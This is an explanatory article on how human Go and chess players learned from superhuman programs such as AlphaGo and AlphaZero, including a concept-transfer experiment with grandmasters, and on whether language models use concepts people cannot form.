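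The best evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters*. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while similar players with access did. The army players could presumably still hear about AlphaGo's victory, so news of it was probably not enough to improve their play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that observing the programs' reasoning processes helps players.

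Players learned some of what the machines had discovered but still played far worse than them. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a person rated 3,900 would beat AlphaGo Zero about once in 1,600 games.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

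Go players had to work out for themselves what to learn from the programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead extracted particular ideas from the chess program and tried to teach them. The researchers represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the program's internal activity. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for the simplest v for which

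v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the internal activity during the preferred line and zₜ⁻ the activity during a worse one. The pattern is therefore at least as strong throughout the line that AlphaZero chose. For concepts that involve avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of these concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know it, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts remained.

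Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the experiment. Each one first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation or name for the concepts, before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
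|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but calculating it from their counts gives about 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than they suggest, though still unlikely to be pure chance.

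In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where it tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, but two of four afterwards.

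The experiment had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played a different one.

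### Are there concepts people cannot form?

The results from chess and Go suggest that people can learn some of what machines discover. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether language models also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They begin with a counting argument:

1. At any moment, a network is in one of many possible internal states. A property, such as "the text is about Paris", picks out some of these states, so every set of states corresponds to a possible property.
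2. A description in words, formulas or code is a finite string of symbols. All such strings can be put in a numbered list, so there are at most as many describable properties as whole numbers.
3. If there are infinitely many states, a theorem by Georg Cantor shows that the sets of states cannot all be put in such a list.
4. Some possible properties therefore have no finite description.

Real networks have a finite number of states, so a long enough list of states could describe any of their properties. Pierucci and colleagues reply that the list might be too long for anyone to use. For example, a network of ten units that are each on or off has 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 100 different symbols allows only about 10²⁰⁰ descriptions of up to 100 symbols, so almost none of the properties has a description that short. For a network of 50 such units,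 a full list of states would have more than a thousand trillion entries.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not show that trained models use any of these properties. Most are arbitrary collections of states with no role in what the network does. The same argument applies to a thermostat, since most sets of temperatures have no finite description either. But the thermostat uses only one set, the temperatures below 20 degrees, which anyone can understand. Anything a network computes has at least one finite description, the network's own code and numbers. Counting possible properties therefore cannot settle whether people can understand the distinctions that models use, which remains an open question.

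Researchers have found many familiar concepts inside neural networks. For example, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's internal activity, although it learned only by playing against itself. Pierucci and colleagues object that researchers usually search for concepts they already have names for, so it is not surprising that they find them. Their objection is a good reason not to conclude that networks lack unfamiliar concepts, but it is not evidence that such concepts exist.

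Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for patterns that researchers can find repeatedly and alter to change the model's behaviour, but that nobody can describe consistently. Such a pattern would show that people lack a concept for it now, but not that they cannot form one. The grandmasters improved on puzzles based on concepts that nobody had named, and even the researchers were unsure whether they had fully described those concepts.

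Stronger evidence would be a pattern that improves a model's answers and that other AI systems can learn, but that experts still cannot use after long training with many examples. Schut and colleagues did not design their experiment to find such a pattern. They discarded every concept that the earlier version of AlphaZero failed to learn, and they showed the grandmasters only four worked examples of each remaining concept.
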